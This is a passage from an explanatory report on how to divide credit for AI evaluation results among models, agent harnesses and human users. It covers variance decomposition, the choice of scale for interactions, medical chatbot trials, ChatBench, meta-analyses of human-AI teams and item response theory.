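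The shares also don't predict what would happen if someone changed one of the causes. Lewontin made this point about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, as part of a wider dispute with biological determinism (Shen and Feldman, *Diversity and its causes*, 2022). Some people had inferred from high heritability that better schooling would do little for IQ. He replied that a trait could have a heritability of 100% and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Similarly, if every agent in a test runs in the same harness, the harness accounts for none of the variance, but a better one might still double every score.

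Holding a cause constant can even increase the variance. Suppose model A scores 90 and model B scores 50 in the first harness, while both score 70 in the second. The variance of the four scores is 200. If a firm standardises on the first harness, the variance rises to 400.

Lewontin thought researchers should study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. He considered it impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. AI evaluators can build such a table more easily, because they can run identical copies of a model in as many harnesses as they like. Human participants are harder to retest, because someone who has already seen the questions is no longer the same test subject.

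He allowed one exception: if model A beats model B by the same number of points in every harness, any mix of harnesses will show that difference. The percentages can still change, because more varied harnesses add more variance. He also warned that a small interaction in a narrow sample is poor evidence that the causes simply add up outside that sample.

### What philosophers added

Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, considers a case where dividing the credit does make sense. Physicists can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, so physicists can compare the two without surveying a population of other particles.

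This suggests that a single joint result can be divided if we can work out each part's effect from the case itself and know the rule for combining the effects. Some work with AI meets that standard. If a person answers the first 40 questions on a test and a model answers the other 60, with no contact between them, counting each one's right answers divides the score fairly. But there is no rule for how many points a pharmacist's judgement adds regardless of which model the pharmacist uses.

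Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to single out genes or environment for credit in an individual case. He also argues that analysis of variance is a bad measure of causal strength even for whole populations, and proposes replacing it.

Another criticism, made by Taylor (2006) in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, is that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from measurable factors. A farmer may know that one variety of wheat does better at one site without knowing which genes or which property of the soil are responsible. Similarly, a ten-point harness effect could come from the memory, the tools or the stopping rule, and someone has to change those features separately to find out which produced it.

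### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether an interaction exists at all can depend on the units. Suppose a model raises the probability of success at a task from 0.1 to 0.3 for untrained people and from 0.3 to 0.5 for trained people. The model adds 20 percentage points for both groups, so the interaction term is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.

Statisticians often use odds instead, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 3.9, whereas going from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies them by only about 2.3. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so the same four-score formula applies:

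| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no model | 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Untrained, with model | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Trained, no model | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Trained, with model | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The interaction term is now 0.00 + 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20 = −0.50. The lecture notes *Interaction* (2023) present the same comparison as a ratio, dividing the odds ratio for both factors together by the product of the two separate odds ratios. Here the ratio is about 0.60, and its logarithm is about −0.5.

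The sign of an interaction can also change with the scale used to measure it. A medical tutorial, *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025), describes a hypothetical disease with a risk of 4% for most people, 8% for those exposed to factor A and 12% for those exposed to factor B. Adding the extra risks predicts 16% for people exposed to both, while multiplying the relative risks predicts 24%. If the true figure were 20%, the interaction would be positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

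The choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote the STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for epidemiology, which describes a consensus that absolute risks suit public health and clinical decisions better. Similarly, a firm with a thousand licences to hand out would gain 200 extra successes from either group, however the odds change. Statistical models of a user's ability often use log-odds, partly because a success rate cannot rise above 100%.

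*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) also discusses "crossover" interactions, in which an effect changes direction. These remain when the scale changes. If model A beats model B in one harness and loses to it in another, this is true in both percentage points and log-odds, because the scores have the same order on both scales.

### Separating the model from the harness

For an AI agent, Wang and colleagues split the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *s* into five terms:

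score<sub>*mhs*</sub> = mean + model effect<sub>*m*</sub> + harness effect<sub>*h*</sub> + interaction<sub>*mh*</sub> + run-to-run error<sub>*mhs*</sub>

Suppose that over several runs, model A averages 70 in harness 1 and 50 in harness 2, while model B averages 40 in both. On one run, model A scores 73 in harness 1.

- The *mean* is the average over all models, harnesses and runs, which is 50.
- The *model effect* is the model's average across the harnesses minus the mean. Model A averages 60, so its effect is +10.
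- The *harness effect* is the harness's average across the models minus the mean. Harness 1 averages 55, so its effect is +5.
- The *interaction* is what remains of the pair's own average: 70 − 50 − 10 − 5 = +5. Harness 1 suits model A better than the two separate effects would predict.
- The *run-to-run error* is the distance of this run from the pair's average, here +3.

The score of 73 is therefore 50 + 10 + 5 + 5 + 3. The four-score formula would give these averages an interaction term of 70 − 50 − 40 + 40 = 20. Both methods describe the same interaction, but the decomposition measures from the overall mean instead of from one corner of the table, so it spreads the 20 over the four pairs as +5 or −5.

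This calculation needs a *balanced design*, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks and the same number of times. Wang and colleagues also gave each model-harness pair the same set of seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. With a balanced design, the squared effects add up to the total variance with no overlap. Leaving run-to-run error aside, the variance in the example is 150. The model accounts for 100 of this, the harness for 25 and the interaction for 25. Each pair needs at least two runs, because the evaluator cannot tell interaction from error with only one.

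When each model is tested in only one harness, and the harnesses differ, the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the harness. If one company tests model A only in harness 1 and another tests model B only in harness 2, the published scores are 70 and 40. The models account for 20 points of the 30-point gap and the harnesses for 10, but nobody could work that out from the two scores.

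Even a balanced design does not settle whether to credit the interaction to the model or the harness. Wang and colleagues include it in the "harness share", which would be 33% in this example. If the model's share also included it, that share would be 83%, and the two would sum to 117%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also counts the interaction toward the harness in one statement of its thesis that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks. Asking whether changing the model or changing the harness moves scores more avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues prove that changing the harness moves scores more on average only if the harness effects are larger than the model effects, because the interaction counts equally on both sides.

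A test of one model in one harness identifies none of the effects. A score of 70 could be a mean of 50 plus effects of 10, 5 and 5, or a mean of 40 plus a model effect of 30 and no other effects. More runs would show the size of the run-to-run error but would not separate the other four terms. Testing several models in the same harness, which Zhang and colleagues call a locked-harness protocol, gives a fair ranking for that harness. To estimate the interaction and count how often two models swap places in the ranking, an evaluator needs their factorial protocol, which varies both the model and the harness.

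### Replacement, addition and fair division

The exam and the laboratory give different numbers depending on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Calculation | Exam | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: what changes if the model takes over from a person working alone? | Model alone − person alone | +20 | 0 |
| Replacement: what changes if the model takes over from the pair? | Model alone − both | −30 | −80 |
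| Addition: what changes if a person working alone gets the model? | Both − person alone | +50 | +80 |
| Fair division: how should the two share the result? | Shapley value | Model 55, person 35 | Model 40, person 40 |

A hospital whose pharmacists already work with a model needs the second row to decide whether the pharmacists are still necessary, while a hospital whose pharmacists have no model yet needs the third. The Shapley value works for dividing a fee or a prize among people who have accepted its conditions beforehand. It is no use as a forecast, because the model in the exam scores 60 alone and adds 50 to a person's score, and no arrangement of the two would produce its Shapley value of 55.

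## Experiments that test people alone, models alone and both together

Researchers fill in a table like the one for the exam by giving the same task to people, to a model, and to people using the model. *Augmentation* means the person with the model does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means the person with the model does better than either one alone. The pair in the exam showed both.

Companies mostly publish the model's standalone score, so buyers have to guess whether people using the model will do as well.

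### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best course of action, choosing from five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and their combined lists became the marking key.

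The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers tested each model alone by giving it the full text of the scenarios and asking it the same questions.

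| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one while talking to a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases. According to the abstract, participants who used the models did no better than the control group, but the detailed results show that they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right in 20% of cases.

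The experiment shows that swapping participants' usual sources for a chatbot did not improve their decisions and made them worse at naming the illness. Because the control group had the internet, the experiment does not show how participants would have done with no help.

### Where the right answers went missing

The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. Averaged over the three models, the model named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when it had the full text. Participants named one in under 34.5%, so more than half of the total loss happened after the model had named a relevant condition. This estimate is rough because a participant could also name a correct condition that the model never mentioned.

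Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Two others, whose scenario was a bleed around the brain, gave GPT-4o the symptoms of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

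The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model advised a person in Britain to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In two others, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more detail.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

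The marking rule may have exaggerated the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions. If the models listed as many conditions alone as they did in conversation, they had more chances to be right than the participants did.

### Simulated patients

Testing people is slow, so some developers use a language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday words and get help from one of the three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, so they did better than the people they were meant to stand in for.

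Simulated patients' scores on a scenario were also a poor guide to how well people did on it. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship between the two. For choosing a course of action, people scored only two or three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, with wide margins of error.

One reason is that copies of the same model behave alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one. Real participants varied much more. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately held back a symptom to test the model. A program told to work from a written case probably also passes on more of it than a person does, though the experiment did not measure this.

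Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people did with a model's help. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

### The doctors in the "model alone" score

The models were working from text that doctors had prepared, so the 94.9% reflects the doctors' work as well as the models' ability. Three doctors had chosen the facts, put them in order and revised them until a trained professional could be in no doubt about what to do. When the other four doctors read the scenarios, their lists included the intended condition every time. Concluding that the models knew the answers and the users got in the way ignores this preparation.

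Finding out those facts is a large part of a doctor's work. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term *preformulation gap* for the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a usable description of the problem. They cite a 1975 study in which doctors recorded a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient, before any examination. That diagnosis matched the one finally accepted for 66 of 80 new patients. A model given a finished case doesn't have to do most of that questioning, so by the information test, some of the credit for the 94.9% belongs to the doctors who wrote the cases.

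The participants had the same text as the models and could have typed in every detail, so the doctors' writing cannot explain the whole gap between the models' 94.9% and their users' 34.5%. The gap comes from what people passed on, how the models responded and what people did with the suggestions. The doctors' contribution matters when someone uses the 94.9% to predict what will happen to a sick person at home, who has no written case to copy from. That person might do worse than the participants, because they do not know which symptoms are important, or better, because they can answer a question about their own body that the scenario did not cover.

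The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions like those patients ask when trying to diagnose themselves. Expert and non-expert judges both accepted only 31% of its 94 answers.

Hua and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026, using versions close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one of their four scripts, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later reveals that they have diabetes and skipped their insulin, a combination that can be an emergency. All three models suggested home care and listed warning signs, and none asked about long-term illness or medication. Across the four scripts, nine of the twelve first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

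The researchers then added a short instruction to ask first and advise later. After that, no model gave self-care advice in its first reply, but still only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication, the question that would have brought out the decisive fact. Each model was run only once on each of the four scripts, so this is a demonstration rather than an estimate of how often models fail. The patients were also scripted or simulated.

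Two further groups would have helped to divide the credit in the main experiment. Doctors could have talked to the models about the same ten scenarios, and the models could have read accounts that patients had written without help. If the doctors had reached 95% in conversation, the skill the public lacked would be knowing what to tell the models and what to believe. If the models had failed with the patients' accounts, much of their success would have depended on how the cases were written. Without those groups, the results support only the narrower claims that these models can usually name a relevant condition when doctors have written up the case, and that members of the British public using them in 2024 usually could not.

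### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested people alone, models alone and both together on the same 396 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks for language models. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some participants had to attempt each of the nine questions themselves before using the chatbot, while others went straight to it.

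The participants could see the question and the four options but could not paste them into the chat. The researchers wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and must put it into words. A student with a worksheet on the screen would paste it, and probably get results closer to what the model gets alone.

Chang and colleagues also had to decide what counts as the model's own result. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter. GPT-4o scored 49% on high school mathematics under that rule, with a few worked examples in the prompt. It scored 85% on the same questions when the researchers let it answer in its own way and extracted the letter afterwards. The second method also predicted more accurately how people would do with the model, with an average error of 10 percentage points, compared with 21 for the single-letter method. Much of what looks like the effect of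 adding a person can therefore come from how the tester questioned the model.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The scores for models alone come from the freer method, and the joint scores come from participants who went straight to the chatbot. The two columns for people alone differ because different people were assigned to each model.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | Both | People alone | Llama alone | Both |
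|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In mathematics and physics, people working with GPT-4o scored higher than people alone but lower than GPT-4o alone, which is augmentation without synergy. People working with Llama mostly scored about the same as Llama alone. In the moral scenarios, they scored 23 points higher than Llama alone but no higher than people alone.

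Working with users lowered the stronger model's score and raised the weaker model's, which narrowed the gap between them. GPT-4o's average lead was 25 points when the models worked alone, 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points among those who tried the question first. Someone choosing a chatbot for users like these might reasonably take the smaller, cheaper model, even though the standalone scores clearly favor GPT-4o.

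Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the participant repeats the question almost exactly, gets an answer and submits it. The researchers then looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but a participant using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of those conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. The participant had often asked a slightly different question or left out something needed to solve it.

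Most of these failures therefore happened before the model answered, whereas in the medical experiment more than half the loss came afterwards. The type of task may explain the difference. A user can copy the single answer to a maths problem, but has to choose when a chatbot lists several possible illnesses.

The chatbots still helped more than they hurt. When participants answered first alone and then with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. No group answered twice without a chatbot, so some of the corrections may have come from having a second try.

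Simulated users also showed some promise in ChatBench. The researchers trained a simulator on the real conversations and tested it on new questions. The correlation between its accuracy and that of real users rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's own score already correlated at 0.61 with the users' results, so the simulator added little in that case.

### Doctors with GPT-4

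Doctors have also done worse than the model they were using, which suggests that a lack of expertise doesn't fully explain the problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 50 American physicians. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and 24 were residents, who have not. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases, using their normal reference sources either alone or with GPT-4.

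Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. GPT-4, too, worked from cases that someone had already written up.

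Other trials found clearer benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about how to treat and manage patients, and those given GPT-4 scored higher than those given only conventional resources.

The contrast is greatest in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model put the correct diagnosis first, and nobody in the control group did.

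A model may help most when it names something the person would not have thought of, and the person knows enough to recognise that it fits. The British experiment used scenarios about common illnesses, and Bean and colleagues say that results might differ for rare ones. But the trials differ in their users, cases and marking, so comparing them cannot show which of these explains the different results.

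### Hundreds of experiments together

Single trials can be unrepresentative, so researchers also combine them in a *meta-analysis*. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people, an AI system and both together. Most of the systems were older kinds of AI that classify or predict rather than write. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers published an update on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

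Both reviews measure differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely the scores are spread). This puts accuracy, speed and quality on one scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
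| Both compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Both compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The two reviews have almost no studies in common, so their agreement is good evidence that this pattern is not limited to older AI systems.

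In the 2024 review, the synergy score varied widely with the type of task. It averaged −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The positive score is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two scores is statistically significant.

Which side was stronger mattered even more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI alone beat people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In one experiment, for example, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds they scored 81% alone and 90% with help, well above the AI's score.

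Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement would have had a lot of influence, because in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, and a simpler reason for part of the pattern is that a much weaker partner has fewer correct answers to contribute.

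Two features of the method make synergy harder to find. The 2024 review excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, such as the laboratory job that needed both the model and the technician, although these are the clearest cases of the two achieving more together. And when researchers compare the pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, chance tends to have inflated that higher score slightly.

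The 2026 update also has weaknesses. AI agents extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether people did better with the AI, but not whether the AI would have done just as well without them.

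### Users, incentives and ageing models

If people are randomly assigned to use a chatbot or a search engine and the chatbot group does worse, the chatbot is the likely cause. A comparison between chatbot users and the model alone is harder to interpret because several things change at once: who words the question, how many messages are exchanged, who picks the final answer and how many guesses that answer contains. The experiment can show that the model's standalone score does not carry over to users, but finding out why requires further groups in which only one of these things changes.

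The result also depends on who was tested. Both the British experiment and ChatBench recruited through Prolific. The 2026 update found that crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, tended to gain less from AI than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such differences as questions for further study, since studies with crowdworkers also differ in other ways. Employees who have used the same model every day for a year might do much better than either group.

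Study participants and real patients also differ in motivation. The British participants received £2.25 each to think about somebody else's illness. A real patient has more reason to read a reply to the end, but may also be frightened or in pain. ChatBench tested the effect of money in two pilot studies and found that a bonus of ten cents per correct answer raised accuracy by about three percentage points. That is a small change, but it is weak evidence of how fear of a serious illness would affect accuracy.

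Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and companies had released several newer generations of models by the time the study was published in February 2026, so its percentages don't measure the performance of current chatbots. They call their results a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the models' scores and their users' scores. The July 2026 tests with scripted patients suggest that models still gave advice before asking questions, which was one cause of the earlier failures.

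### Whether joint tests should be the standard

Some researchers conclude that evaluators should routinely test people and models together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson made an economic case for this in 2025, aiming to keep human work valuable. They proposed randomised trials to measure how much a change in the AI is worth to the people working with it, and lasting public competitions between teams of people and AI.

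Part of the argument is that developers improve what evaluators measure. A test that always gives the model a complete question doesn't reward it for asking about missing information, which is what the person with the gallstones scenario needed it to do. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a varied group of real users before any public release in healthcare. Their results support this, since neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have revealed the problem.

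Tests with people are expensive. A developer can repeat a standalone test on every new version of a model, whereas this experiment needed 1,298 people to test three models. Joint scores are also harder to compare, because a company that recruits more skilful users will report a better result with the same model. Evaluators could reduce both problems by using standalone tests for routine checks and saving tests with people for models that are close to release.

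A more basic objection is that a joint score can hide what a model could do unaided. Someone who saw only the joint scores in ChatBench would think that GPT-4o was just 5 or 9 points better than Llama-3.1-8b. If a company then used Llama in software that answers questions with nobody checking, it would give up 25 points. Similarly, the score of under 34.5% in the medical results could lead a hospital to reject a model that might work well with nurses who write up each case first.

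The mistake could be more serious when evaluators are testing whether a model is dangerous. The failure of untrained volunteers to get harmful help from a model is weak evidence of what an expert could get from it, or of what it could do in a harness that supplies complete instructions and checks each step. Evaluators who replaced standalone tests with joint ones would then understate what the model can do.

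## Measuring the user's skill and the model's ability separately

If a hundred pharmacists do well with one chatbot, the chatbot may be good, or the pharmacists may be unusually skilled at using it. Their average score fits both explanations. Researchers can partly separate the two by having the same people also work alone or with other models, and checking whether they still do well without that chatbot.

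### Ability minus difficulty

People who design school exams face a simpler version of this problem. Two pupils may each get seven out of ten, but if one of them had harder questions, the equal scores hide a difference in ability. *Item response theory* gives every pupil a number for ability, θ, and every question (or "item") a number for difficulty, *b*. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

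P(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>)

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 73% |
| +2 | 88% |

The log-odds that a pupil answers a question correctly equal the pupil's ability, θ, minus the question's difficulty, *b*. A computer program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers. A question therefore counts as hard if able pupils often miss it, and a pupil counts as able for getting hard questions right. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so researchers have to choose a zero point, usually the average ability.

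AI evaluators can apply item response theory to models instead of pupils. An exam may have thousands of pupils, but a benchmark may have results for only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, 2026) examines when the method supports claims about AI benchmarks and when it risks distorting them, including when there are few models or their abilities do not follow a bell curve.

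### Two abilities for each person

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, extended the theory to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. They estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a rough assumption about each number, revises it in the light of the answers and reports how uncertain the result still is. A simplified model of this kind has two equations:

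- alone: log-odds of success = θ − *b*
- with AI: log-odds of success = κ + *g* − *b*

Here κ is the person's skill at working with AI, set to average zero, and *g* is the AI model's contribution for an average user. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a θ of 0, so each has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 when working alone. If they then use the same AI model, with a *g* of 1, and Ana's κ is 0.5 while Ben's is −0.5, her chance rises to 82% and his to 62%, a difference that could not be predicted from their solo scores.

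Riedl and Weidmann estimate that, after adjusting for task difficulty and user ability, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because the comparison is with people working alone. The distinction matters because Chang and colleagues, who tested the same two models in ChatBench, found that GPT-4o alone outperformed its users in mathematics and physics.

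Skill at working with AI was distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People with better *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else does and doesn't know, did better with AI but no better alone. This fits the British medical experiment, in which many participants left out symptoms that the model needed.

However, the study didn't assign people to be good or bad at taking another's perspective, so something correlated with that ability, such as clear writing, could be the real cause. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's answers varied with moment-to-moment changes in the same person's perspective-taking. A fixed trait like writing skill can't explain that variation, but a question that confused the person might.

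They also found that less able users gained the most from AI, even though the most able still had the best results. Measuring gains in percentage points can produce part of such a pattern. If a model adds 1.5 to everyone's log-odds of success, a person who succeeds 30% of the time alone gains 36 points, while one who succeeds 80% of the time gains 15.

### What makes the split possible

Suppose Ana scores 80 with agent A and 70 with agent B, while Ben has used only agent A and scored 60. Ana's scores suggest that A is 10 points better than B, and the scores with A suggest that Ana is 20 points better than Ben, so a researcher can predict that Ben would score 50 with B. If Ana had used only A and Ben only B, nobody could tell whether a gap between their scores came from the people or the agents. With hundreds of people, random assignment makes the agents' average scores comparable, because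 each agent gets a similar mix of users.

The prediction for Ben assumes that A is 10 points better for everybody. If he actually scored 70 with B, the two agents would be equally good on average, and each would suit a different person.

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in a large test of AI agents at work. The researchers randomly paired 93 American freelancers with five agents for 386 sessions on tasks from the freelancers' own occupations. Two of the agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, also graded the results out of 100, and the researchers averaged the two marks to limit each grader's bias towards its own work. The statistical model treats each score as the sum of the agent's skill, the worker's skill and noise. It has no interaction term, so it treats any benefit from a good match between a worker and an agent as noise.

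After each session, the system compares the pair's score with its prediction and divides the difference in proportion to the variance of each partner's rating and of the noise. Suppose it predicts 70 and the pair scores 80. If the variance is 1 for a well-known agent, 4 for a new worker and 5 for noise, the agent's rating rises by one tenth of the 10-point difference, or 1 point, and the worker's rises by four tenths, or 4 points. The system treats the other 5 points as noise.

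The ranking changed when people were involved. Shao and colleagues also ran three of the agents alone on the same tasks, using instructions that an AI researcher had written:

| Agent | Rating from work with people | Average score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The agent that ranked first when working alone was the one that ranked last when working with people. However, the solo scores are close together, and they also partly reflect the skill of the researcher who instructed the agents.

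The method can estimate how much better one agent is than another, but the data cannot show how much of a score is due to the agent and how much to the worker. If someone added 10 to every agent's skill and subtracted 10 from every worker's, all the predicted scores would stay the same. The 74.8 therefore should not be read as the points Claude Code contributed to an average result. For the same reason, Shao and colleagues say that ratings are meaningful only within the same group.

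Their statistical model also seems to understate the uncertainty. It gives a probability above 99.9% that Claude Cowork, a version with a graphical interface, is better than Claude Code, which uses the same language model. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their own sessions, Cowork came first only 71% of the time and Claude Code 23%. The resampling is probably the better guide because it relies less on the assumed size of the noise.

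A further assumption is that one difficulty number describes a question both with and without AI, but some questions that are hard for people are easy for a model. Chang and colleagues used the accuracy of people alone and of the model alone on each question to predict the accuracy of people using a chatbot. The predictions correlated with the actual results at only 0.63 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.55 for those who first answered without it. Some of the mismatch is measurement error, because each question had a limited number of answers, but the two standalone scores clearly miss much of what determines how well people do with the chatbot.

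The theoretical paper *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) criticises Bayesian methods for fitting joint performance without specifying the conditions necessary for a pair to outperform both of its members. The paper also cites a proof that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining a person's and an AI's answers uses only their overall accuracy. To outperform both members, a pair needs some indication of which one is likely to be right on a particular question.

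Finally, these models usually treat ability as fixed during the test. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that school tests can change what pupils learn, and that benchmark results shift as developers update their AI models. The assumption fails for both the user and the AI when a worker learns to use an agent over five sessions while the supplier replaces its underlying model.

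### Replaying the prompts

Researchers can save a person's prompts and give them unchanged to another model, instead of estimating the person's skill. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, did this with DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two generations of OpenAI's text-to-image software.

The researchers asked people to reproduce a target image as closely as they could. Each person got one of 15 targets and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting their prompts. No participant knew which version they had. The final sample of 1,893 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts.

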